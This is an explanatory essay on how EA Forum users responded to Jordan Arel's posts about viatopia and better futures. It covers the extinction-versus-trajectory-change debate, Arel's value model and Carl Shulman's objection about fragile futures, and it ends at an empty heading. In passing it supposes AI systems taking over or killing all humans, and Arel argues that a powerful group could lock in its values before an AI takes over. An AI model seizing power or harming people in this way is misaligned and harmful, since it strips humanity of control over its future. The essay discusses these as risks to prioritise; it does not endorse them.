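# How the EA Forum responded to Jordan Arel's posts on viatopia and better futures

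## Arel's viatopia posts and the comments they received

The philosopher William MacAskill coined the term "viatopia" in *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, for a state of society that can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. In a later essay, *What Sort of Post-Superintelligence Society Should We Aim For?*, he described it as an intermediate society that is "on track for a near-best future". Unlike a utopia, a viatopia can be described without saying what the best society looks like, only what would put people in a good position to find out. In his sketch, a viatopia has very little risk of catastrophe, room for many moral outlooks, many futures still open, and careful deliberation before any major decision.

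The idea belongs to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now. Much longtermist effort goes into reducing extinction risk, the chance that humanity dies out, and people in these debates usually consider advanced AI the largest source of that risk. Better futures work aims instead to raise the value of the future if humanity survives, out of concern that humanity could survive but make far less of its future than it could have. Building a viatopia would be one example of this work.

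Jordan Arel is an independent researcher who writes about viatopia and better futures on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2021 he drafted a book on broad strategies for preventing catastrophe and improving the long-term future, which he thought of calling "Ways to Save The World" or "Paths to Utopia". He discovered effective altruism later, in January 2022, and moved to Berkeley to do research and community building.

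### The posts

The earliest of the posts is Arel's *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* (2025), posted on 29 June with "Requesting Reviewers" added to the title. Arel used "Optimal Reflection" to mean the best feasible process for working out what humanity should do with its future, and he argued that extra work on it might be worth more than extra work on AI safety. He wrote the post for Existential Choices Debate Week, a Forum event he had requested, but published it three months after the event took place in March 2025. He included a disclaimer that he did not yet endorse any of the post's conclusions. He mentions viatopia only briefly, as what he believes is MacAskill's name for the subject of Arel's own unpublished book.

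The rest form a series that Arel entered in an essay competition. He posted first versions of four essays on 21 October 2025 and revised versions on 31 October. His series page, *Building Cooperative Viatopia* (2025), summarizes each.

- *Introduction to Building Cooperative Viatopia* comments on two chapters of the book behind the competition, and argues that new institutions and shared tools would make it practical to let the far future guide a wide range of decisions.
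- *Why Viatopia is Important* argues that dozens or even hundreds of considerations interact to determine how good the future is, and that examining them all together may be worth orders of magnitude more than taking them singly.
- *Viatopia and Buy-In* argues that AI companies, governments and the public could each come to support viatopia, although most people would find a direct proposal to settle the far future by superintelligent reflection very strange.
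- *Shortlist of Viatopia Interventions* argues that practical work can start now, and proposes projects that range from an incubator for new organisations to a website where researchers post their most important insight of the day.

Arel planned two more essays, one on a market that would put a price on every side effect of a transaction and one on how societies raise children. He had not posted either on the Forum by September 2026.

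### The competition

The competition accompanied *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection from Oxford University Press. Toby Tremlett, who ran it for the Forum, set out the rules in *Announcing the Essays on Longtermism Competition* (2025). Entries had to respond to a chapter or theme of the book, and authors had to post them by the end of 20 October "anywhere on earth", which is noon on 21 October in UTC. Arel's four essays are timestamped from 11:26 to 11:59. He acknowledged the rush in a note at the head of *Shortlist of Longtermist Interventions*, the first version of the fourth essay, where he said the execution was closer to a middle draft than a final one. He later added that an AI had ghostwritten the essay.

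Tremlett screened the entries for plausible winners. A judge then scored each remaining essay for originality and quality of argument, with quality counting for two thirds of the score, and a second judge reviewed the top ten. The panel included MacAskill and two of the book's editors, Hilary Greaves and David Thorstad.

In November, *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition Winners* (Tremlett, 2025) announced three winners out of 67 entries. Aaron Bergman won first prize for an essay on suffering that no amount of happiness can offset. David Goodman and a writer who posts as Arepo shared second place. Arel did not win a prize, and the announcement does not comment on any of the essays that didn't win. The rules had promised no feedback.

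The result is hard to interpret. The judges reviewed the entries that Tremlett sent them, but he did not publish that list, so it is unclear whether MacAskill or anyone else on the panel read Arel's essays, or which version they read. The panel seems unlikely to have been closed to Arel's theme, because Arepo's essay made a similar argument. It said longtermists should aim for much longer and much better futures, not merely try to avoid extinction.

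### Karma and comments

Karma is the Forum's vote score for a post or comment. The figures below for the June post and the revised essays come from Arel's list of posts as it stood on 23 September 2026. The figures for the first versions come from the EA Forum's *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition* (2025), which lists everything posted under the competition's tag, as it stood on 5 June 2026.

| Post | Reading time | Karma | Comments | First version: karma | First version: comments |
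|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive…?* (June) | 11 min | 19 | 1 | – | – |
| *Introduction to Building Cooperative Viatopia* | 19 min | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| *Why Viatopia is Important* | 20 min | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| *Viatopia and Buy-In* | 19 min | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| *Shortlist of Viatopia Interventions* | 33 min | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The nine posts drew two comments. Both are automatic summaries from SummaryBot, an account the Forum's staff use for this purpose.

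The comment on *Shortlist*, which the EA Forum Team labels as auto-generated, summarizes the 33-minute essay in a paragraph and eight key points. This is useful to someone deciding whether to read the essay, but it isn't evidence that anyone did. Summaries of this kind restate the author's case with the author's emphasis, without testing claims or raising objections. The phrase "concrete blueprints" in this one paraphrases Arel's ambitions and isn't a reader's verdict on whether the blueprints would work.

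The EA Forum Team's summary of the June post includes a point headed "Risks and dependencies acknowledged" that readers could mistake for criticism. It says that reflection only matters if humanity survives AI, and that AI companies and policymakers are difficult to win over. Arel raised the first caveat himself, as well as the worry about policymakers. The summary is wrong about AI companies, which Arel counted as a hopeful sign because he thought their values were close to the ones behind Optimal Reflection. It also makes a more minor error by placing the post in a debate week that had ended three months earlier. The notice under each summary invites readers to point out such errors, but nobody did so on either post.

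### How much the low numbers can show

Karma is an imprecise measure, especially when scores are this low. The EA Forum defines it as a net total and gives the example of a post that reaches 6 karma through five votes, one of them against. A score of 6 could also come from two people who both liked the post. Votes differ in weight, too: according to the EA Forum's *Vote strength*, an ordinary vote counts for one point until the voter has 1,000 karma, while a strong vote counts for 4 points from 250 karma and 5 from 500.

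This matters because a post's score includes its author's own vote, which the author can make a strong vote. Arel had 439 karma in May 2025 and 581 by September 2026, so in October 2025 his strong vote was worth 4 or 5 points. Two of the first versions have exactly 4 points. If he gave them a strong vote, quite possibly nobody else voted on them. On the same assumption, other people contributed between 0 and 6 points to the revised essays and about 15 to the June post.

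Arel's revised essays, at 5 to 10 karma, scored above the middle of the field for the competition. Leaving aside notices from the organisers and editors, 56 posts by other people carry the EA Forum's tag for it. More than half of them have 3 karma or fewer, and 26 have no comments. Part of Arel's lead comes from vote weights, since a newcomer's own vote counts for one point and 20 of the 56 posts have a score of exactly 1. Because entries very commonly got little or no response, it would be a mistake to treat silence as a judgement on viatopia in particular.

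Arel's posts on other subjects also drew few comments. None of the twenty posts he published between April 2025 and September 2026 received more than two, whether the subject was decision theory, artificial sentience or export controls on AI models. The June post has the highest score of the twenty. The size of Arel's audience may have limited the readership of the viatopia essays as much as their content did.

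Several other explanations are possible, though no reader has confirmed any of them. The most obvious is length. The four revised essays take 91 minutes to read, and anyone who wants to object to the argument of the series, rather than to one paragraph, has to read much of that first. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Bergman's winning essay takes 26 minutes to read and has 81 karma and 34 comments. Jim Buhler's entry, on people's unawareness of many of the effects of their actions, takes 34 minutes and has 43 karma, though only one comment.

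The way Arel released the essays probably did not help their reception. Arel posted the four revised versions between 2:58 and 3:00 UTC on 31 October, so votes and attention were liable to be split among four long pieces on one subject. The first versions were at a greater disadvantage. In a note on *Shortlist of Longtermist Interventions*, Arel wrote that the series was temporarily off the Forum's front page and would return after updates. Few people would have come across it, and those who did had a good reason to wait. The admission of AI ghostwriting may have put others off.

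Posts with low karma can still draw discussion. Richard Chappell's entry *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* has 12 karma, barely more than *Shortlist*, and ten comments. It takes five minutes to read, and its title states a position that a reader can dispute straight away. A list of a dozen or more projects gives a critic less to argue against, because doubting one project leaves the others unaffected. This is a guess about readers' behaviour, but it fits the pattern better than the idea that they had weighed Arel's case and found it either convincing or hopeless, since either reaction tends to produce at least one comment.

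The last possibility is that people responded privately, and some of the most thorough responses may be in comments on drafts that only Arel and his reviewers have seen. In June he asked anyone with detailed feedback to message him for links to the essay in Google Docs, which directed the most careful criticism away from the Forum. Arel has written that when he asked MacAskill for feedback, MacAskill shared the *Better Futures* essays with him, which led him to update some of his own ideas. In a 2026 comment on another writer's post, Arel was still linking to the draft of his long essay on reflection and inviting feedback.

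## Should preventing extinction come first?

A reader could accept everything Arel says about viatopia and still think that the next researcher or dollar should go to AI safety. EA Forum users debated a version of that choice during Existential Choices Debate Week, from 17 to 23 March 2025. Arel had asked for the event but doesn't know whether it would have happened anyway.

### What the Forum voted on

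Users placed their avatars on a slider to show how far they agreed that, on the margin, reducing the chance of "our extinction" is better than increasing the value of futures where "we" survive. In *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*, Tremlett (2025) explained that "on the margin" meant asking where the next talented person or funder, with no prior preference, would do the most good. Voters therefore had to consider tractability, or how much progress an additional unit of work on a problem would bring. Tremlett also made the two options mutually exclusive, so preventing extinction did not count as a way of improving the future.

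The awkward word in the statement was "our", which Tremlett defined as Earth-originating intelligent life. Under that definition, it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems killed every human and went on to live good lives. During the week he held a written question-and-answer session, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), where MacAskill pointed out that this definition put most AI safety work on the "better futures" side. He expected few people who properly understood the statement to agree with it. One voter said they had ignored the definition.

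According to Arel, the mean and median votes were about the same and barely favoured increasing the value of the future. He took this as a sign that a large workforce might be willing to work on Optimal Reflection. The result is weak evidence for that, because a vote for better futures could also be a vote for AI safety. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher whose proposal for reflective governance Arel cites, voted against the extinction side but wrote that AI risk "deserves most attention". He thought AI risk was almost entirely about how good the surviving future would be. Other voters took the same side because they expected the future to contain a lot of suffering, which doesn't commit them to Optimal Reflection either.

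Several of those who favoured extinction work gave tractability as their reason. A user called Bella agreed with the statement mostly because she thought the alternative was not very tractable. Another voter thought better futures were probably more important but "much less tractable".

The user jackva also objected to holding the debate at all, arguing in *jackva's quick takes* that settling the question would have no clear upside because few projects fall predictably on one side or the other. At the symposium, another user, OscarD, also had difficulty separating the two goals, because a more cautious and wiser transition to superintelligent AI would both make extinction less likely and improve the futures in which humanity survives. But he said that methods for keeping AI systems under control look more attractive if extinction is the main concern, and work on the rights of digital minds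 does if it isn't.

### The replies to Arel's question

Arel wrote one of the symposium's opening comments on 16 March, the day before the live session. He noted that MacAskill had recently said on a podcast that work on trajectory change seemed likely to be significantly more valuable, on the margin, than work on extinction risk. Trajectory change here means a lasting change in how good the long-term future is, other than by preventing extinction. Arel asked what crucial considerations were behind this claim and why MacAskill thought each one favoured trajectory change. "Crucial considerations" is Nick Bostrom's term for factors that could overturn a judgement about what to do once people understand them.

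Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, replied on 17 March. He said MacAskill would give the best answer, then listed some questions. How tractable is each kind of work? Can anything besides reducing extinction risk have a predictable and persistent effect on the far future? How good is the future by default, and how good are the best attainable futures? This answered the first half of Arel's request but not the second, since John didn't say how he would answer any of the questions. On 21 March, Arel called the list "spot on" and said he was close to finishing a very long report on these questions. He also asked which search terms and authors would lead him to "the field" John had mentioned, but John did not reply.

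Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, objected on 17 March that a paper by MacAskill and Finn Moorhouse assumes without argument that aligning superintelligent AI is possible. On 19 March he added that the timing of extinction is another crucial consideration, because if extinction is near and likely, as he believes, work on trajectory change probably won't have time to produce results.

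David Manheim thought the point about alignment was critical and asked John and MacAskill whether they disputed it. John said there was a "large minority chance" of successfully aligning superintelligent AI this century. Manheim and Colbourn both pressed John on what he meant, but he gave no percentage. The discussion then turned to whether a less intelligent species can control a more intelligent one, and Manheim argued that it can if the gap is small and the effort sufficient.

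MacAskill did not reply under Arel's comment, but he answered part of it elsewhere in the symposium. OscarD had suggested that extinction work is more tractable because it has more allies, while work on values is more neglected, and asked which effect dominates. MacAskill thought neglectedness did. Using the US government's figure of about $10 million per statistical life, he estimated that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all by 0.1 percentage points. He didn't expect anyone to spend that much, but he took this as a sign of latent demand for preventing such a catastrophe, and saw no similar demand for, say, putting the resources of other solar systems to their best use. Two users doubted the calculation, including Tremlett, who objected that officials designed the figure for much smaller trade-offs.

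### How Arel's comparison works

Arel's June post tried to quantify the choice by comparing work on Optimal Reflection with AI safety work. Its candidates for Optimal Reflection include the Long Reflection, a period in which humanity, once safe, would study its values before making irrevocable decisions, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would collectively want if they knew more and thought faster. In Arel's preliminary model, work on Optimal Reflection is plausibly five times as valuable in expectation as AI safety work on the current margin. The post's disclaimer also applies to this estimate, although Arel thought the essay had a reasonable chance of containing some important findings.

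Arel wrote that the two kinds of work would be exactly equal in value if Optimal Reflection had a 33% chance of happening, humanity had a 44% chance of securing itself against extinction, and successful reflection made the future ten times as valuable. This assumes that both kinds of work are equally tractable and that reflection does not significantly increase extinction risk. He found it counterintuitive that, with the other conditions unchanged, work on reflection would be worth only 4/3 as much as work on preventing extinction even if reflection made the future infinitely more valuable.

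The post does not derive these figures, but a short formula reproduces them. What follows is a reconstruction, not Arel's published model. Let S be the chance that humanity survives, R the chance that reflection succeeds if humanity survives, and k the factor by which successful reflection multiplies the future's value. Extinction is worth 0, and survival without successful reflection is worth 1. The expected value of the future is then

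E = S(1 − R + kR)

A small increase in survival (S) adds 1 − R + kR times its size, and a small increase in reflection (R) adds S(k − 1) times its size. With S = 4/9, R = 1/3 and k = 10, both multipliers are 4, so a percentage point of survival is worth as much as a percentage point of reflection. As k grows without limit, the value of a percentage point of reflection approaches S/R, or 4/3, times the value of a percentage point of survival.

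The ratio stays low because reflection matters only if humanity survives, as Arel conceded. The formula accounts for this, so the more valuable reflection is, the more humanity would lose by going extinct before it happens. This is a strength of the post, since multiplying by an enormous k alone would have inflated the case for reflection.

But the 4/3 depends on the choice of R. If reflection had only a 5% chance of success, raising k from 10 to infinity would more than triple its relative value. Arel's conditions allow any chance up to 33%, so his remark about infinite value holds near his break-even point but not across the whole range.

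In the next table, R stays at 1/3 and k at 10, while the chance of survival and the relative tractability of reflection work vary. Tractability means percentage points gained per extra unit of work. Each entry is the value of reflection work divided by the value of extinction work.

| Chance of survival | Reflection a quarter as tractable | Equally tractable | Five times as tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
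| 10% | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| 44% | 0.25 | 1 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.56 | 2.2 | 11 |

Colbourn put the risk of extinction this century at around 90% unless governments enforce a moratorium, which corresponds to the top row. At those odds, reflection work has to be more than four times as tractable as AI safety work to be equally valuable. More optimism about survival helps Arel's case, but if the two are equally tractable, the ratio can't exceed 2.25 even if survival is certain. For the ratio to reach five, reflection must be either more tractable than AI safety or much less likely than one in three to succeed by default. Arel says that tractability is the deciding factor.

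MacAskill reached a similar preference with a different argument. In *Better Futures* he compared the scale of the two problems, using an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10% of the possible value. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise expected value from 8% to 10% of the maximum, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. At Arel's break-even point the equivalent ratio is only 1.2, mainly because he gives reflection a one-in-three chance, so a surviving humanity can already expect 40% of the best outcome. Arel's case therefore depends far more on tractability than MacAskill's does. Scale alone can't determine where additional effort should go, and MacAskill concedes that tractability is the strongest argument against better futures work.

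Arel's model also doesn't match the debate it was meant to inform. The model uses AI safety as a stand-in for preventing extinction and gives no value to futures in which AI takes over, but many of those futures count as survival under Tremlett's definition. Someone who adopts that definition can't conclude from the 99% row alone that reflection beats AI safety by two to one, because most AI safety work would no longer be aimed at raising S.

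### From neglectedness to tractability

Arel expects reflection work to be tractable mainly because so few people do it. He estimates that 1,200 people work in AI safety and 100 or fewer in Optimal Reflection, though he calls these figures very rough. He expects a field that small to have easy opportunities left, such as founding the first organisation dedicated to it. He also expects early attempts to help show whether progress is possible.

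The value of a twelvefold difference in headcount depends on how quickly returns diminish. A common simplification is that each doubling of the effort on a problem brings the same amount of progress. An extra person then adds twelve times as much to the smaller field, provided that a doubling achieves as much in both fields. At Arel's break-even values, reflection work would still be five times as valuable if a doubling there achieved only about 40% as much as a doubling in AI safety. It would break even at about 8%. The post doesn't show how Arel arrived at five, so this is only one possible derivation, but it does show that, with his headcount, reflection could be a much harder problem than AI safety and an extra person working on it could still be as valuable.

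The weak point is the assumption that doubling the number of people would achieve anything. If a hundred people haven't found a useful project, two hundred might not find one either. Arel admits that reflection lags furthest behind AI safety in governance, where people working on AI safety have concrete proposals to put to policymakers and those working on reflection still have to design theirs. In the comments on Tremlett's announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman suggested that people should spend most of their effort identifying the best ways to improve surviving futures, rather than comparing the two goals in the abstract. By that standard, Arel's figure of five has very little support until someone names the projects.

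MacAskill gave the best reply to this worry in the symposium. He argued that when hardly anyone has worked on a problem, nobody knows enough to be confident that it is intractable, and that this uncertainty justifies at least enough investment to find out. He was most moved by the precedent of work on AI takeover, which had seemed very intractable to him a decade earlier, when there was almost nowhere to work or donate. He turned out to be wrong, as research clarified the problem, machine learning advanced, and new organisations gave people places to work and donate.

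The precedent is encouraging, but MacAskill picked it because it worked out. Fields that looked hopeless and stayed that way are less likely to come to mind. AI safety also became tractable partly because researchers got systems they could experiment on. Arel hopes that advanced AI will make reflection more tractable too, by helping to design the process and then carry it out. That could happen, but it would help later rather than now.

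The headcount is open to dispute. One participant in the discussion thread pointed out that nearly all political movements want to steer humanity in a better direction, and worried that effective altruists regard this as an obscure concern of their own. Someone replied that very few of those movements are planning for a world where highly capable AI is common. John raised a related difficulty at the symposium. He sees trajectory changes roughly as long-term power grabs on behalf of certain values, and powerful people already compete hard for power. He still thought neglectedness provisionally favoured changes that wouldn't shift power until the distant future, since few people compete for power that far ahead.

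A field can also be small because nobody funds it. In May 2025, Arel asked in *Is there any funding available for (non x-risk) work on improving trajectories* whether it was true that work like MacAskill's was ineligible for money from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, major funders of effective altruist projects. If so, that would explain why so few people work on it without implying that earlier researchers had tried and failed, which would help Arel's argument. It would also make it hard for willing researchers to do more of this work.

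### Short timelines

In January 2026 Arel tried to get the Forum to debate reflection separately from extinction. In response to *Propose a debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026), he suggested the statement that the vast majority of the value of futures in which humanity avoids existential catastrophe depends on people carrying out a thorough process of reflection. In the terms of the reconstruction, this sets S aside and concerns only whether k is very large. Nobody replied, but the proposal got 14 karma and made the final ten. *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)* (Tremlett, 2026) records that it got 20 there, against 59 for the leading proposal, on democratic backsliding.

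On 19 May, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) took up the wider question in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, defending the older priority on preventing extinction. She argued that the effects of most attempts to change the world disappear, often within years and almost certainly over millennia. To her, extinction is a clear case of lock-in, an event or process that permanently narrows the range of possible futures, so preventing it seems like one of the few things people can do now with a predictable effect on the far future. Hutchinson allowed that advanced AI might make other things permanent too, for instance by making a dictator immortal. She was inclined to give non-extinction risks somewhat more priority than before, but worried that she was partly deferring to the mood around her.

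Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, had raised the same worry about washing out at the symposium. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely. Under Hutchinson's post, MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%, and the chance of one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation at over 50%. He accepted that the second figure should be lower if it counts only effects people could predict. The gap also depends on his view that an AI takeover would not stop civilisation from spreading, so it is not an argument for moving people out of AI safety.

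Ben Millwood, another commenter, questioned whether extinction is as special as Hutchinson suggested. Preventing extinction this decade has an enormous long-term effect only if the risk later falls and stays low. Otherwise it only delays extinction. The usual reason to expect a permanent fall is that humanity will spread through space, but Millwood pointed out that this expansion might also preserve ideas and social structures. That gives some reason to doubt Hutchinson's asymmetry, though survival could still be easier to lock in than good values.

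Arel joined the thread on 24 May with a comment that has 2 karma and no replies. He wrote that AI safety is now less neglected than trajectory change "by a couple orders of magnitude", which would be about 100 to 1. Eleven months earlier he had put the ratio at 12 to 1, and he didn't explain the change. Four days before Arel's comment, MacAskill had estimated a gap of one to two orders of magnitude between AI safety and a narrower field, work on extreme concentration of human power through AI.

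Arel's next clause says that this difference "is not enough to compensate for the lower tractability of trajectory change". Taken literally, that gives the argument away to the other side. Everything else in the comment points in the opposite direction, so he probably meant that lower tractability is not enough to cancel out the difference in neglectedness. Even on that reading he had given ground, because he now described trajectory change as the less tractable of the two. (He must have meant how hard the problem is, leaving aside how many people work on it.)

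The rest of Arel's argument is about time. He expects advanced AI soon, and expects it to concentrate power and leave most humans largely irrelevant to what happens next. Even if nothing became permanent straight away, most people could be losing their chance to influence the long-term future. Colbourn expects advanced AI equally soon, but concluded that trajectory change would come too late to matter because humanity would go extinct first, leaving nobody to do the reflecting. Arel had argued in June 2025 that a powerful group of people could lock in its values before an AI could take over, because the group would start with existing advantages while an AI would have to build up power from nothing. If he is right, it could be too late to prevent this by the time alignment is solved.

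Short timelines raise the stakes of trajectory change without making it easier, and they give a research field that starts with a hundred people less time to find out what works. Arel came close to saying this when he wrote that trajectory change is so neglected that "it's hard to even say how tractable it is", and that it seems worth having at least a few people look at it. This claim is much more modest than the fivefold estimate and much easier to accept, because acting on it would take only a few researchers and leave AI safety with nearly all of its own.

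## Carl Shulman's objection about fragile futures

Arel's second argument for reflection, after neglectedness, rests on the claim that crucial considerations multiply together. He made this argument in October 2025, when he was using the name Deep Reflection for a comprehensive examination of all crucial considerations, meant to find a strategy for the best achievable future. The most direct objection to it comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written with Nick Bostrom about digital minds.

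### How the considerations multiply

In the first version of *Why Viatopia is Important*, Arel estimated that there were "dozens to over a hundred" considerations and thought each might change the future's value by a factor of two, ten or more. When these effects multiply rather than add, each mistake reduces all the value left after the other mistakes, instead of removing only one consideration's share.

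Suppose there are thirty considerations and each mistake halves the value of the future. A society that gets all thirty wrong ends up with about a billionth of what it could have had. One that gets 27 right ends up with only an eighth, or a thousandth if each mistake divides the value by ten. Arel also doubted that people can safely work on the considerations one at a time, because someone who improves a system of government, for example, might make other things worse without noticing. He was slightly more cautious in the revised essay, where he wrote that the considerations seem to multiply "in expectation" and that only some of them have such large effects.

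MacAskill and Moorhouse had already proposed a similar but narrower model in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the *Better Futures* series published by the research organisation Forethought. Their "multiplicative factors" are qualities of the future itself, such as how society treats digital minds, who gets the resources of other star systems, and whether the population is the right size. Their toy model has N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is their product. Its expected value is 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 with five factors. One low score is enough to ruin a future that does well otherwise. In their example, six factors average 0.78, but one of them is 0.03, so the product is only 0.02.

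Arel's list also includes empirical, strategic and epistemic considerations, such as how societies change over long periods, how to keep options open, and how to build institutions that discover the truth. He thinks these make the challenge harder than MacAskill and Moorhouse's model implies. Including them also makes the multiplication harder to justify. If people fail to work out whether digital minds can suffer and then mistreat them, that one loss would appear on Arel's list as both an epistemic mistake and a moral one. He gives only examples of each kind of consideration, so it's hard to tell how many of the hundred are independent.

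### What Shulman argued

Shulman made his objection in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill's Forum summary of *No Easy Eutopia*. ("Eutopia" means a near-best future.) He accepted that if the future's value is the product of many factors, we should expect a future far worse than the best possible one, which leaves a lot to gain. But the same assumption implies that after any intervention, people will still get many other factors wrong. Raising the value of the future from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum is a tenfold improvement, but still leaves it "a bunch of orders of magnitude off".

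Shulman compared this with worlds that are not fragile, where better epistemics, better bargaining and greater wealth systematically lead people to get things right. Success in one of those worlds means reaching the optimum. He concluded that preventing a catastrophe that would derail such a world, for example a permanent dictatorship by a human or an AI, is much more valuable than working on the "hyper-fragile cases".

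His argument is about where effort does the most good, not which kind of world is more likely. Someone could be nearly certain that the future is fragile and still do the most good by acting on the small chance that it isn't. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, from April 2026, Moorhouse pointed out that even a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could be wildly better than the world today.

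Shulman's comment doesn't mention Arel or crucial considerations, but Arel took it as a critique of his framework. He was right that it applies, since it has more force against a hundred factors than against five. The first version of his essay credited Shulman with the insight that value is fragile, although Shulman was arguing that the fragile cases matter least. Arel dropped that credit from the revised essay and said he was unsure he could do the argument full justice.

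The revised essay also describes Shulman's comment as "now retracted", which could suggest that he changed his mind. The Forum page *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies* shows that he posted the comment twice and retracted only the duplicate. He replaced the duplicate's text with a note explaining the removal, and the Forum's standard notice that the author no longer endorses the comment appears below it. MacAskill wrote there that he had responded on the other copy, which still contains the full argument and has no such notice. Arel probably linked to the wrong copy.

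### A numerical example

Suppose the value of the future is the product of ten factors, each at 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Perfecting one factor raises the value from about 0.001 to about 0.002. If there are only three factors at 0.5, perfecting one raises the value from 0.125 to 0.25. Both futures become twice as good, but the absolute gain is 128 times larger with three factors.

Suppose that someone doesn't know which of these worlds they are in, and that perfecting a factor takes the same effort in both. Most of their expected gain comes from the three-factor world as long as its probability is above about 0.8%. If the other world has a hundred factors instead of ten, most of the expected gain comes from the three-factor world at almost any probability worth considering.

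The review *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have around 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one, so work on flourishing, even if extremely intractable, is probably more important than work on survival. That follows if we are certain that the future is fragile, because survival alone would then preserve almost no value. If we are not certain, Shulman's argument gives most of the weight to worlds where survival is very valuable, so it also favours preventing extinction.

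The same reviewer objected that a product of factors between 0 and 1 can never be negative, whereas the future could be worse than extinction, for instance if people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. This was a criticism of MacAskill and Moorhouse, but it is also a problem for Shulman's argument. If a fragile future can be far worse than extinction, preventing the worst outcomes there could produce a large absolute gain, so it would be a mistake to dismiss those worlds.

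### MacAskill's replies

MacAskill replied that Shulman's conclusion depends on how many factors there are: "If 100, then yes. If 5, then maybe not." He suggested that the best case for impact might be a future whose value is the product of relatively few factors. This is awkward for Arel, whose estimate of "dozens to over a hundred" factors includes the number at which MacAskill agreed with Shulman.

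MacAskill also said that people could improve all the factors together, "in a correlated way". In the notes to *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay in the series, he gave one reason this helps, which is that a fixed amount of improvement does more good when spread over many factors than when concentrated on one. In the ten-factor example, adding 0.5 to a single factor doubles the value of the future, while adding 0.05 to each of the ten multiplies it by 2.6, though the result is still only about 0.0025.

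Correlation itself has a much larger effect. With five independent factors, the toy model gives a future an expected value of 1/32. If the factors always rise and fall together, the expected value is 1/6, even though each factor's average is unchanged. With ten factors, the figures are 1/1,024 and 1/11. The expected value is higher because a society that does well on one factor then does well on all of them.

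Correlation also makes it more likely that everything goes wrong at once. This matters little in a model where the worst possible score is zero, but it could matter a great deal if futures can be worse than extinction. MacAskill noticed another uncomfortable implication, that a single decision-maker might produce a better future than many would, even if that person did somewhat worse on each factor. He found the argument intriguing but urged caution because centralised power has a terrible record. The argument also fits badly with his own sketch of viatopia, which allows for many moral outlooks.

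MacAskill agreed that Shulman's argument works if a world is non-fragile because people there converge on the right moral views and act on them. He thought it fails if the world is non-fragile because the true moral theory is easy to satisfy, for instance because there is a low limit to how much value any future can have. In that case, the fragile and non-fragile worlds differ in what counts as valuable, and half of the maximum on one theory needn't be worth as much as half of the maximum on another. In *No Easy Eutopia*, he and Moorhouse gave the example of astronomers in the 1920s discovering that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If every theory's best future counts as 1, that discovery would have cut the weight of theories without an upper limit to less than a billionth of what it had been, which they considered absurd.

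### Arel's answer

In his first version, Arel wrote that the critique "misses a key point", namely that automated macrostrategy research could greatly increase people's capacity to analyse the considerations. Macrostrategy is, roughly, research on which priorities matter most for the long-run future. In the revised essay, he built his answer on the critique instead. He agreed with Shulman that non-fragile worlds are worlds with better epistemics, and argued that automated research is a way to get them. It could give people good enough answers to design a few self-reinforcing interventions on broad features of society, which would leave humanity in progressively better positions. He added that even without such tools, people could probably find some good proxies for progress, as they have in AI safety.

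Arel's proposal reasonably answers one part of the objection. Shulman assumed that interventions fix some factors and leave many others wrong, whereas Arel proposes to improve the process by which people deal with all of them, which is a version of MacAskill's correlated improvement. Whether it works depends on how good the process is and how many factors there are, as these calculations for independent factors show.

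| Number of factors | Value if each is at 0.5 | Value if each is at 0.9 | Level each must reach for a value of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.00003 | 0.993 |

If research raised every factor from 0.5 to 0.9, a future with ten factors would improve greatly, but one with a hundred would still be close to worthless. At the upper end of Arel's estimate, the process would have to get each factor more than 99% right for humanity to achieve even half the possible value. He could avoid this problem by saying that many of his considerations overlap or share a cause, which seems plausible. But then there are fewer independent factors than he claims, and the large numbers no longer support the claim that comprehensive reflection is worth orders of magnitude more.

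Arel mostly accepts Shulman's conclusion. He agrees that the valuable worlds are the ones where people get things right systematically, and he recommends a few broad interventions instead of a hundred separate ones. In a comment on another Forum post, he narrowed the problem further, to two factors that he expects to determine the vast majority of future value if humanity avoids existential catastrophe: whether a comprehensive process of reflection takes place, and what share of resources people then use as it recommends. The title of his January 2026 post, "If we get primary cruxes right, secondary cruxes will be solved automatically", also sounds closer to Shulman's picture than to one in which a hundred considerations all need attention.

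Whether good epistemics will arrive without extra help remains in dispute. If wealth and AI will produce them anyway, Shulman's advice to guard against a derailment looks better than Arel's; otherwise, it makes sense to build the tools early. MacAskill gives Arel some support. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he called macrostrategy research done by AI particularly promising and suggested that donors pay for the computing power, because there would plausibly not be nearly enough of this work by default. He was not replying to Shulman, though Arel guessed that he might agree with using the argument that way.

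### What AI would have to be able to do

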